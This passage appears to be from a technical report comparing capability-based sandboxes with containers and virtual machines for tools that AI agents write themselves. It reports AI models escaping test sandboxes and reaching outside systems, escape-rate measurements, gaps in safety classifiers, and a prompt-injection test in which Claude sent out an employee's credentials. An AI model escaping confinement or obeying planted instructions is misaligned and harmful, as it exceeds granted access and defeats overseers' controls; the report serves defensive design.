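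Least authority can supply the missing description. If a new tool holds only a read-only folder and a mail sender, everything it does outside its own memory goes through those two objects, which people have already described. The host can apply AGENTCAP's or PACE's checks whenever the tool sends mail, instead of relying on a schema for the tool itself. For a WebAssembly tool, the checks would go on its imports. The published tests of both systems used the benchmarks' own tools, so they don't show how well this works for self-written tools.

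The host also has to label what the new tool returns. It usually cannot determine which inputs affected which part of the output, so to be safe it has to treat every input as affecting all of the output. If a tool reads a private report and a web page, its output is labeled both private and untrusted. After a few such tools have run, most of the agent's data would carry both labels, and much of its work would need approval. PACE partly avoids this by searching for copies of protected values, including several standard encodings, but it misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments, which a self-written tool could easily produce.

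The host can track data more precisely when it can analyse the tool's code. TACIT's wrapper for classified data accepts a new function if the compiler can establish that it is pure. CaMeL's interpreter could follow data through a tool written in its restricted Python. But CaMeL's protection relies on the planning model having seen only the user's request. If an agent wrote a tool after reading web pages, the tool could bring steps planted in those pages into a later plan, so its code would need an "untrusted" label too.

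Alhindi's graph check also suits new tools fairly well, because it uses the capabilities they hold and needs labels only for the underlying functions. Alhindi's system fixes the whole team before it starts, so a registry would have to repeat the check whenever an agent adds a tool or passes on a capability. This is practical because the check is a simple graph search. It could flag a tool that connects private mail to a public website before the tool first runs.

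None of these checks can determine whether permitted content is true. A stranger could email an announcement for a nonexistent talk, and the agent would post it on Friday, as the user asked.

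## Escape risk compared with containers

The attacks in the previous section succeeded even though the enforcement layer worked as designed. Enforcement layers also fail, so a developer choosing between an ordinary container and a capability design needs to know how each one fails and how much damage that causes.

A tool can exceed its intended limits in four ways. The enforcement layer may have a flaw, or someone may have misconfigured it. The tool may have more permissions than its task needs, which leads to misuse rather than escape but can cause the same harm. Or the tool may read another program's data through the processor they share, without opening a file or a connection.

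Incidents disclosed in 2026 illustrate the first three, all from tests of how well AI models can attack computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a configuration mistake connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. In the third, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports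 that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

The models in these tests had instructions to attack something, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often an agent that tidies documents would do the same. They do show that each of these failures can happen to experienced teams.

The table compares what has to go right in four designs. A hypervisor is the program that divides a real machine among virtual ones.

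| Design | Code that must be correct | What people must set up correctly | What a grant covers | Barrier to leaks through the processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel and the program that starts containers | Folders, network, user account, kernel privileges | Everything in the container | Separate processes |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and its simulated devices | Shared folders and network | Everything in the machine | Separate memory for each machine |
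| Capability-safe language | The compiler or engine, the libraries beneath it, every wrapper | Code that loads first, and the objects each tool receives | One object, for one tool | None between tools in one process |
| WebAssembly host | The runtime and every host function | Each module's imports and their limits | One module | Extra checks in the compiled code |

### Flaws and the amount of trusted code

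Programs in a container send their system calls straight to the host's kernel, and a flaw in any part of the kernel that they can reach may let a tool escape. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code. Most are drivers for hardware that a given server doesn't have, but the rest is still very large. Developers can use a seccomp filter to reduce how much of the kernel a container can reach. They can also use gVisor, which puts a second kernel, written in a memory-safe language, between the container and the host. This second kernel handles most system calls itself and passes far fewer on to the host.

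A virtual machine narrows the interface further. The kernel inside the machine is not part of the enforcement layer, so a tool that takes it over still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in a simulated device, such as a disk or network card, to get out. On a Linux host, part of the hypervisor usually runs in the host's kernel, so that kernel still has to be correct, but the tool can reach little of it.

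Hardened JavaScript and Cloudflare's isolates depend on a JavaScript engine. The engine translates code into machine instructions, and speeds it up by guessing what types of data it will handle. An attacker may have written that code, and a mistake in the translation can let it read and write memory directly. Varda and colleagues acknowledged that exploitable flaws are more common in V8 than in hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. A hypervisor does nothing this complex with the code it confines, which helps explain the difference.

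WebAssembly is a simpler language than JavaScript, but its runtimes also have to translate hostile code correctly. In April 2026 the developers of Wasmtime, the runtime that `wasm_agent.py` uses, fixed twelve security flaws at once. They had found eleven themselves in three weeks by having AI tools search the code, according to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026). Two flaws were critical, which doubled the number of critical flaws in the project's history. Both could let a module use memory outside its own, but neither affected the combination of compiler and processor that most production systems have used. Three others were in the code that passes text between components. A minor flaw could leak data from one instance to another, which matters to a host that runs many agents' tools side by side.

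The search found nothing new in its third week, which suggests that these tools had found what they could, but not that the runtime was free of flaws. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) lists another flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10, that was fixed only in later versions. It affected Wasmtime's limits on file access, not its separation of memory, so it resembles the failures of language sandboxes in the code connecting untrusted programs to the outside.

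The number of known flaws mostly reflects how hard people have looked, so these numbers don't show that Wasmtime is less safe than Linux. But the size of the enforcement layer matters more now that finding flaws takes less effort. Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos Preview examine 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed about 91%, but by 22 May 2026 the projects had adopted only 97 fixes. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in one of Anthropic's benchmarks. An attacker with such a model can search a large enforcement layer faster than its maintainers can repair it, and the model that writes an agent's tools may itself be the attacker.

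### Wrong configurations

A misconfigured container can allow an escape even if the kernel has no bugs, because the kernel enforces whatever settings it is given. A container has many settings, including which host folders appear inside it, which account its programs run under, and which special kernel privileges they keep. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, published in March 2026, found that advanced models could reliably escape containers with common configuration mistakes when prompted to, but solved none of the hardest scenarios.

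In the December 2026 Help Net Security article *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door*, a researcher at the security company Escape reports that agents got out of misconfigured containers but never out of hardened ones, which used either gVisor or runc, the standard program for starting containers. Escape sponsored the article, so the result should be treated with some caution, but it agrees with AISI's earlier one. Together they suggest that a developer who uses containers should worry about the settings before worrying about unknown flaws in the kernel, though OpenAI's incident shows that models can exploit unknown flaws too.

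Moving to a virtual machine does not correct a wrong setting. If someone connects the machine to the internet by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's four cases, a tool can use the connection without attacking the hypervisor. Such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time because nothing stops working. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Staff found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while collecting transcripts for outside reviewers. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

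Capability designs have an advantage over containers because a tool that starts with no permissions fails visibly when someone forgets to grant one. However, Cloudflare gives tools internet access by default, and IronClaw gives them access to the workspace by default.

Separate grants also mean more settings to get wrong. If a person makes a serious mistake in 1% of configurations, a single container for all tools has a 1% chance of being misconfigured. With twenty tools that each have their own grant, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Each mistake exposes much less because it affects only one tool, but people will have to fix such mistakes fairly often.

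A gap in a sandbox does harm only if something uses it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of Anthropic's test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

Later in November, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described tests that gave models routine tasks and put something that would help finish them outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then misbehaved there far less often than earlier models. The two sets of figures probably differ because reaching outside is a broader measure than using what is there.

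Simple measures, such as telling the model the sandbox's rules or giving it a way to report gaps, reduced reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96%. But these measures work by changing the model's choices, and a tool it has already written runs without a new decision by the model. If that tool's code reaches through a gap, it will keep doing so until someone rewrites it.

### Grants that are too broad

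AISI's testers had a reason to allow internet access, which was standard in their cyber tests at the time. They have since stopped allowing it. No enforcement layer could have helped, because the model used a connection it was meant to have, but a design can make it easier to grant less access.

All programs inside a container or virtual machine share its permissions. Amazon's approach for cloud agents adds a check on what leaves the environment. Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* describes the "box" as a strict layer of ordinary software outside the agent. The agent runs in an isolated environment that can send network traffic only to a gateway. The gateway controls which tools are available to the agent and checks every call against a policy, so a planted instruction can change what the agent attempts but not what the gateway allows. In Brooker's example, a policy lets a refund agent make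 refunds of less than 500.

For that policy to hold, the runtime must block every other route to the network, the gateway must apply the policy correctly, and the tools behind it must not have side effects that the policy's author overlooked. Brooker notes the last condition and thinks cloud services mostly meet it because they already expect hostile clients. The example limits the size of each refund but not how many the agent can make, so a misled agent could make many refunds of 499 unless another rule prevented it, such as the limit of one refund per order that Brooker also mentions.

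The policy identifies the caller as the refund agent. If that agent has written twenty tools that run inside the box, each can reach the gateway under the same identity, so a tool for formatting receipts could issue refunds. The gateway would need a separate identity for each tool to tell them apart. Alternatively, a capability runtime inside the box can limit access by giving the gateway connection only to the tool that needs it. In either case, someone other than the tool's author must decide which tools get access.

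### Twenty tools and ten credentials

A small calculation gives a rough estimate of how much separate grants can reduce credential leaks. Suppose an agent has written twenty tools that use ten credentials, such as API keys. Each tool needs one credential, and two tools share each credential. Every tool has a 2% chance of compromise over some period, and a compromised tool leaks every credential it can read.

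If all the tools run in one container and can read everything, a single compromised tool exposes all ten credentials. The chance that no tool is compromised is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the expected number of exposed credentials is

10 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 3.3.

With separate grants, a credential leaks only if one of its own two tools is compromised:

10 × (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 0.4.

Separate grants thus reduce the expected loss to about an eighth, because an incident usually exposes one credential instead of ten. The chance of losing at least one credential is 33% in both cases, since any compromised tool leaks at least the credential it needs.

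The capability layer might itself fail. Let q be the probability that it does, and assume that the failure exposes all ten credentials. The advantage disappears when

10q + 0.4(1 − q) = 3.3,

which gives a q of about 0.30. The layer could therefore fail nearly a third of the time before one shared container would have been the better choice.

This figure assumes that the container never breaks, which favours the container. A break would not raise the expected loss of 3.3, since a compromised tool inside can already read every credential, but it would add other losses, such as the host's own files. The figure also assumes that a failure of the layer exposes the credentials even if no tool is compromised, as when a bug prints them all in a public log. If a compromised tool has to exploit the flaw, the layer's expected loss is 3.3q + 0.4(1 − q). At a q of 0.30 that is only about 1.3, and it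 reaches 3.3 only if the layer always fails.

The most important assumption in the calculation is that tools are compromised independently, and it favours separate grants. But one model wrote all twenty tools and may have repeated a mistake or copied the same poisoned library into each. In the extreme case, all the tools are compromised together 2% of the time and otherwise none are. The expected loss is then 10 × 0.02, or 0.2 credentials, with or without separate grants. Real tools will fall between these two cases, so the eightfold reduction is close to the most that separate grants can achieve in this example.

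The loss falls because access is divided among tools instead of shared, and this doesn't require object capabilities. Twenty containers that each hold one credential would also bring the loss down to 0.4. Capability runtimes have low enough overhead to divide access this way for every small tool, and they allow finer limits, such as five messages to one address.

### What containers do better

Containers run any program. An agent can install a video converter, a compiler written in C, or a Python library that nobody has reviewed for capability safety, and the kernel applies the same limits to all of them. Capability-safe languages exclude most of this software until someone tames it, and mistakes in taming become holes in the enforcement layer. A WebAssembly host needs a module compiled for it and a set of host functions, each of which may have a flaw like the one in Wasmtime's file access.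 A developer who uses a container relies on one boundary that many people use and test, rather than on wrappers that may have had only one reviewer.

A container can also isolate the build process, which a WebAssembly sandbox around the finished tool does not cover. One container can hold the shell that a builder like IronClaw's uses, the compiler and the unfinished tool.

Teams that don't use a container often use something worse than a well-designed capability runtime. A team that cannot rewrite its Python tools may try to filter dangerous functions out of Python, or run the tools with no boundary because the better design isn't ready. Such a team would reduce its risk more by using a hardened container now than by planning to adopt Hardened JavaScript next year. The container would have access to few folders, hold no credentials and have no general internet access.

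This is a strong argument for using a container, but a weaker one for putting all twenty tools in the same container, because that does not protect the ten credentials from any of the tools inside.

### Why browsers separated their processes

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of weaknesses in a time-saving technique used by nearly all modern processors. Suppose a program checks whether position 500 lies within a list of 100 items. If the length of the list is slow to arrive from memory, the processor predicts that the check will pass, because earlier checks did, and carries on with the next instructions. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results of those instructions, but the memory they loaded stays in the cache, a small and fast store. A program can work out what is in the cache by timing how long different pieces of memory take to load.

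An attacker can use the processor's wrong guesses to read data that a program is not allowed to access. The instructions that run because of a wrong guess read a secret byte and then load one of 256 pieces of memory, depending on the byte's value. The processor discards the byte, but the piece it loaded now loads faster than the others, which reveals the byte's value.

Lampson's timing channel, described earlier, works only if a program that has the secret deliberately sends it. Spectre can leak a victim's data without such a program, as long as the data is in memory that the processor can reach.

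Browsers were especially exposed because they often ran pages from different sites in the same process and relied on the JavaScript engine to keep them apart. A processor can bypass the engine's checks during speculative execution, so a script in an advertisement could in principle read another site's password even if the engine had no bugs. Browser makers first reduced the precision of the clocks available to scripts, but this only slowed the attack because a script can build its own clock, for example by having a second thread count continuously. Browser makers also added checks to compiled code but could not be sure that these covered every variant of the attack.

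The more lasting defense was to run different sites in different processes, as Google did in desktop Chrome in 2018 and Mozilla in Firefox in 2021. Each process has its own table of memory addresses. If another site's password has no address in that table, a wrong guess normally can't expose it.

Two of an agent's tools in separate Hardened JavaScript compartments may share a process, and the language cannot guarantee that one won't read the other's data through a Spectre attack. Endo withholds the clock, which makes the attack harder, while IronClaw's tools could all read it. Wasmtime adds Spectre protections to the code it compiles. These measures help, but a host that runs tools from mutually distrustful agents should still give each agent its own process.

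Like the covert channels described earlier, Spectre leaks bits but not references, so credentials are most at risk. Keeping them in a separate process, as CapSeal's broker does, therefore helps protect them against Spectre as well as ordinary copying.

Containers have an advantage here because each one already runs as separate processes, and virtual machines also keep their memory separate. But both usually still share physical processors, and researchers have found related attacks that cross both kinds of boundary. Makers of processors and operating systems have released fixes for the known attacks. These fixes often reduce speed, and only separate hardware rules out this kind of leak entirely.

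### Proving an enforcement layer correct

Testing can miss a flaw that a proof would rule out. The best-known kernel with such proofs is seL4, which is capability-based and on which Alhindi ran isolated agents. Its developers proved, with a computer checking each step, that its code does what a mathematical specification requires. Further proofs show that a program cannot gain access beyond what the capabilities in the system allow.

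This was possible because seL4 is small. It has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At the same rate, a million lines of code would need about 2,300 person-years, so nobody has tried to prove all of Linux correct. File systems and device drivers, which Linux keeps in its kernel, run as ordinary programs on seL4, so a flaw in one does not automatically compromise the rest of the system.

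AI has made such proofs much less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that software turned each test into a precise statement, and Claude then proved that the test program would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs while writing them.

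A proof checker can check 180 million lines of proof, which no person could read. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the checker is a small program that has itself been verified. It rejects an invalid proof however persuasive the text looks, so a model that makes a mistake has to try again. It would reject the proof even if the model were deliberately trying to get a flaw through.

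People still have to read the statement that was proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point is sound. Anthropic's proofs rule out memory errors in programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor type that few servers use. They would not reveal that a mail wrapper accepts an extra recipient in the subject line, since that involves no memory error. seL4's proofs assume that the hardware works and that someone has distributed the initial capabilities correctly. They do not cover leaks through timing, and they cannot prevent misuse of granted functions, as Alhindi's tests on seL4 showed.

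A proof also has to be updated when the code changes. Researchers had formally verified the rules by which Wasmtime's main compiler translates instructions. Version 32.0.0 changed some of those rules and introduced one of the two critical flaws, but nobody updated the model behind the proof. When the developers updated it after the AI search, the verifier flagged the same bug, according to the Bytecode Alliance. They now plan to run the verification on every change to the rules.

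For self-written tools, the most useful components to verify are probably small. A loader, a credential broker or a fifty-line mail wrapper has a short specification that a person can check, and Swasey and colleagues have already shown what such a proof looks like for wrappers. The JavaScript engine or the kernel underneath will remain unproved for longer, but a verified interpreter could avoid part of this problem. OpenNET describes an interpreter that Claude wrote in Rust for a subset of Python and worked on with the verification tool Verus. Many agents write their tools in Python, so a verified interpreter with no built-in access to files or the network would suit them well if it supported enough of the language.

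### Layers that fail together

Most careful designs combine several boundaries. AISI ran each container in its escape tests inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that got out of the container was still isolated from real systems. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running coding agents, enforces rules that the agent cannot change while running. According to NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026), NemoClaw blocks network traffic unless a rule allows it, and the rules can depend on the program making the request and the web path requested. NemoClaw fixes file access when it creates the sandbox, keeps the agent's configuration in a folder the agent cannot alter, and limits the number of processes. Even an agent under an attacker's influence cannot loosen these rules, which prevents the problem in IronClaw, where an agent could write its own tool's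 permissions.

NemoClaw's rules are less suited to tools that an agent writes itself. NemoClaw removes compilers and other build tools from the sandbox, so an agent like IronClaw's, which writes tools in Rust, would have to compile them elsewhere. And if NemoClaw identifies a program by its executable file, it can't distinguish between the agent's Python scripts, because the same interpreter runs them all. Permission for one script to contact a website would then apply to the others. A capability runtime inside the sandbox could enforce separate permissions for each script, with NemoClaw limiting the damage if that runtime failed.

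Combining two layers adds much less safety when some causes of failure defeat both. If each layer fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If instead a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both, they fail together about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often. Nearly all of those joint failures come from the shared cause, so reducing either layer's other failures would hardly help.

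Sandbox layers can easily share a cause of failure. Two nested containers rely on the same kernel. Escaping both a WebAssembly host and the container around it requires different flaws, which is better, but one delayed update may leave both unpatched. A capable attacker is also a shared cause. A model that has escaped the first boundary is probably good at escaping, so its chance of getting through the second is higher than average.

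A second layer of isolation may not protect credentials that are kept inside it. Suppose a WebAssembly host runs inside a container and keeps all ten credentials in its own memory. A tool that escapes from its module can read them, and if the host may use the internet, the tool can send them out without escaping the container. The container still protects the rest of the machine, but the credentials would have to be kept in a broker outside it.

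Anthropic's four incidents also involved more than one layer of protection. The models were supposed to have no internet access, and released Claude models have additional safeguards against hacking. The testers had switched those safeguards off, as is usual in such evaluations, and had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Both decisions were reasonable in a sealed environment, but not after a configuration mistake gave the models internet access. Nothing alerted the testers or the model that the other safeguards were now needed.

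## What least authority costs users, developers and agents

Someone has to decide what each tool may do, and someone has to write the software that enforces the decision. People who find this too much work tend to switch the protection off. Agents may also finish fewer tasks under tighter limits.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's computer. At launch it could read files freely but asked for approval before changing a file, running a command or using the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks, as people who saw more prompts paid less attention to each. Users approved about 93% of them. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

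A high approval rate could mean that most commands were safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a prepared environment, without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users may do better, because the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts. But users would have to reject dangerous commands several times as often for the prompts to offer much protection.

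This weakens the case for the intersection rule, which gives a new tool only the requested capabilities that an independent reviewer also allows. A reviewer who rejects one dangerous request in seven adds little protection beyond the manifest rule, under which the tool's author decides which capabilities it gets.

Phone users behaved in much the same way when Android listed an app's permissions at installation. *Android Permissions* reported an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions. Only 3% of survey respondents could correctly answer all three questions about what permissions meant, so more attention alone would not have been enough.

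Asking users for permission too often can leave an agent with more ambient authority than asking rarely would, because some users turn the prompts off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover any Python or Node program, so they also cover Python tools that the agent writes itself. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

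People seem to look harder at fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plans were probably poor, so closer attention doesn't explain the whole gap. But approving a new tool's permissions is more like approving a plan than a single command, because one decision covers everything the tool does later. Setting limits in advance also removes most of the prompts. When Anthropic added a sandbox that let commands write only in the project folder and blocked the network by default, prompts fell by 84%.

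Anthropic has since given most of these decisions to a second model, a classifier that reviews actions before they run. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier let 17% of those through, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

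A classifier is an attractive substitute for grants because it requires none in advance, but it suits self-written tools less well. Anthropic gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's calls, without the results of those calls, to prevent the agent or a web page from manipulating it. If the agent wrote a tool in an earlier session, the classifier may receive little more than the tool's name and arguments. A grant limits what the tool can do even if the classifier approves the call.

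### The powerbox

When a program requests access, the user has to work out why. A powerbox removes the need for a separate request. It is a trusted file chooser with access to all the user's files, while the application has access to none of them. When the user picks a file, as they were going to do anyway, the powerbox gives the application access to that file.

CapDesk, an experimental desktop written in the capability language E, worked this way. Polaris, a later prototype from Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, applied the idea to ordinary Windows XP programs. When a user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied it to a folder that a restricted account could use, started Excel under that account, and kept the copy and the original synchronized. If the user chose "Open" in Excel, Polaris replaced Excel's file window with the powerbox. Excel also had standing access to files it needed on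 every run, such as fonts and shared libraries.

A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that spreadsheet, but it couldn't search the user's other documents. It could still send the open spreadsheet to a stranger, because the test version did not limit network access.

About 25 Hewlett-Packard employees used Polaris from June 2005, along with some people outside the company. Most were hardly aware of it, and one executive used it for several days before the developers told him it was there. The trial was small, but it is good evidence that fine-grained limits need not bother people. Some programs broke, including many games and the encryption program PGP. Spreadsheets that refer to other spreadsheets also worked poorly, because the user had chosen one file and the program needed several.

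Karp, Stiegler and Close later applied the same principle to sharing files between machines. According to the summary in *awesome ocap*, a list of object-capability resources, their program SCoopFS handled authentication and encryption without showing them to users, and based its security decisions on the files and people that users selected.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, has something close to a powerbox for folders. The user selects a workspace folder, and the agent's code runs in a virtual machine that has access to few of the user's other files. A folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without deletion, and users can understand this choice even if they can't judge a shell command.

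Choosing a file in a window is also safer than naming it in a message. In a test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that looks for departures from the user's instructions would not flag this, because the instructions came from the user. With a powerbox, pasting the prompt would not have given Claude access to the credentials unless the employee also selected the credentials file.

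### When nobody is there to choose

A powerbox needs a person at the screen, but people often want agents to work while they are away. If a tool then needs a file that nobody selected, the agent has to do without it, wait, or use a broader grant it already holds. Claude Code's auto mode stops and prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. When it runs without a user interface, it ends the process instead.

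Choosing in advance works for predictable tasks. The weekly summary always reads the same folder and writes to the same address, so the user can select both once. Choosing in advance works less well when an agent discovers what it needs along the way, as when it traces an error into a second project the user never mentioned. Polaris's linked spreadsheets posed the same problem.

Under the caller rule, the agent can still choose what to give each tool while the user is away. For example, it can pass a formatter one of the hundred documents it holds. The rule does not limit the agent itself, so a practical arrangement is for the user to choose what the agent holds, perhaps by giving it named objects as in Endo Familiar, and for the agent to divide those things among its tools.

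### What developers have to write

Developers have to supply the objects that users and agents hand out. They can tame an existing library by exposing only its safe parts, or write a new interface around it. For TACIT, which checks an agent's Scala code before running it, Odersky and colleagues wrote about 1,000 lines of infrastructure that all agents and tasks share. Each new set of tools also needs typed declarations. These took a few hundred lines for each of two simulated customer-service departments, about as many as the JSON descriptions they replaced.

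At 300 lines per service, an agent that uses ten services would need 3,000 lines of declarations on top of the shared 1,000. Most of the service-specific lines only describe what a tool takes and returns, and an agent can draft them from existing descriptions for a person to review. The shared part is harder to staff because whoever writes it needs to understand capture checking, an experimental feature of one language.

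IronClaw's developer guide reflects the same trade-off. It recommends sandboxed WebAssembly tools for sensitive credentials, such as those for email and banking, and for core features that someone will maintain long-term. It recommends MCP, despite the lack of a sandbox, for quick prototypes, one-off integrations and anything a good MCP server already does. Developers must write WebAssembly tools themselves, in Rust, and these tools cannot keep a connection open in the background. MCP servers can, and ready-made ones exist for services such as GitHub and Notion.

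This is sensible advice for trying out an idea in an afternoon, but prototypes often stay in use. The recommendations also conflict when a good MCP server exists for a sensitive service such as email. Models that write Rust quickly now do much of the work of building a sandboxed tool, which weakens the case for the unsandboxed shortcut.

### Why Google retired Caja

A capability layer also has to keep up with changes in the platform beneath it. *Google Caja* describes how Google's system of that name made JavaScript safe to embed by parsing a script and replacing parts of it with secured versions. Such a system has to account for every browser feature a script might use, and browsers keep gaining features.

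Google used Caja in Apps Script, which lets people add scripts and small interfaces to Google Docs. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Vulnerabilities in Caja Tool* reports that Michał Bentkowski, a bug bounty hunter, found several flaws in Caja that attackers could have used to run their own scripts on Google's Docs and Developers sites. Securitum, a security company, says that Apps Script programmers could by then choose between Caja and an iframe, which the browser itself isolates from the surrounding page.

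Google scheduled the Caja option to end on 30 June 2016, and Google's *HTML Service* lists the iframe as the only remaining sandbox. Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021 and stopped accepting even security fixes. Google's notice says nobody had been actively maintaining Caja to keep up with current research. Surf Wiki's *Caja project* also cites known vulnerabilities as a reason.

Google could use iframes instead of Caja. Browser makers maintained them anyway, and they were good enough for displaying a stranger's interface. Iframes are coarser, but they didn't require a separate team to follow every change in JavaScript. Caja's retirement therefore doesn't show that its capability rules were wrong. Any capability layer with few users faces the same maintenance burden. Hardened JavaScript faces less of it because it can build on features that are now part of the language, such as `Object.freeze`,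 whereas Caja had to rewrite scripts.

### What agents lose

Odersky and colleagues tested whether TACIT's rules made agents perform worse. On τ²-bench, an agent helps simulated customers change flights or return purchases. The researchers ran each task ten times with three models, using both ordinary tool calls and TACIT. They tested one model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real programming issues.

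| Model | Tasks | Ordinary tool calls | TACIT | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Airline | 43.8% | 45.2% | +1.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Retail | 53.3% | 57.0% | +3.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Airline | 58.4% | 61.0% | +2.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Retail | 75.1% | 77.5% | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Airline | 57.8% | 58.6% | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Retail | 74.6% | 75.5% | +0.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% | −1.7 |

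The last change, computed from the unrounded scores, amounts to five issues out of 300 and could easily be chance. Odersky and colleagues suggest that programming relies more on shell commands, which are awkward to express through TACIT's library. If so, the loss could matter for self-written tools, because many of them are scripts that rely on shell commands.

TACIT's developers attribute its gains on τ²-bench to clearer return types and the compiler's error messages. But unlike the other agents, TACIT's agents wrote programs instead of making calls one at a time, and those programs had to obey capability rules. Writing programs may have helped more than the capability rules hurt. A comparison with agents that write unrestricted code would separate the two effects.

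On τ²-bench, agents had to retry only 0.32% to 7.93% of their snippets, depending on the model and the department, and they usually retried those once or twice. Typical mistakes were mishandling missing values and forgetting to escape a dollar sign in text. All three models are well behind the strongest ones available now, which would probably make fewer such mistakes. Compilation took less than a second once the compiler had warmed up.

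The wrapper for secret files did not reduce completion either. In TACIT's leak experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Sonnet's large gap may be an artefact, because without the wrapper the model sometimes ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection. AGENTCAP and PACE, which check calls at run time, reduced task completion by 1.7 to 7.2 points in the AgentDojo tests described earlier.

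These results cover tools that developers supplied. An agent that keeps a registry would also run into problems whenever a grant was too narrow, since a tool that worked on one input could fail on a later one that referred to a folder it could not open. None of these experiments measured such failures.

### Choosing grants automatically

If users approve too much and developers have little time, software could choose the grants. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this for online accounts. Services such as Gmail already define "scopes", each of which lets an app perform certain operations on a user's account. MiniScope reads the service's documentation and places a scope below any other that allows the same operations and more.

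The agent submits a plan listing the operations it wants to perform. MiniScope then solves a small optimisation problem, in which xₛ is 1 if it requests scope s and 0 otherwise:

minimise Σ cost(s) · xₛ

such that every planned operation falls under at least one requested scope.

The breadth of a scope is the number of operations it allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each planned operation separately can allow more operations than necessary. If one planned operation needs a scope that allows three operations and another needs a scope that allows four, with no overlap, the two scopes together allow seven. A single scope that covers both planned operations might allow only six. Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one route through the hierarchy that can authorise them.

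When the agent needs a scope it does not already have, MiniScope prompts the user to approve it for one operation, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials itself and checks every call before forwarding it.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on requests that a language model had written for ten real services. When they also asked models to choose the scopes, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best answer in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. The stronger models' errors were mostly requests for too much access. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time, not counting the time users took to answer.

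Companies also ask for more permissions than their tools need. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 operations when its tools needed 32. It could modify and delete mail, although its interface advertised only reading. Zhu and colleagues found six such cases among the connectors of ChatGPT and Claude.

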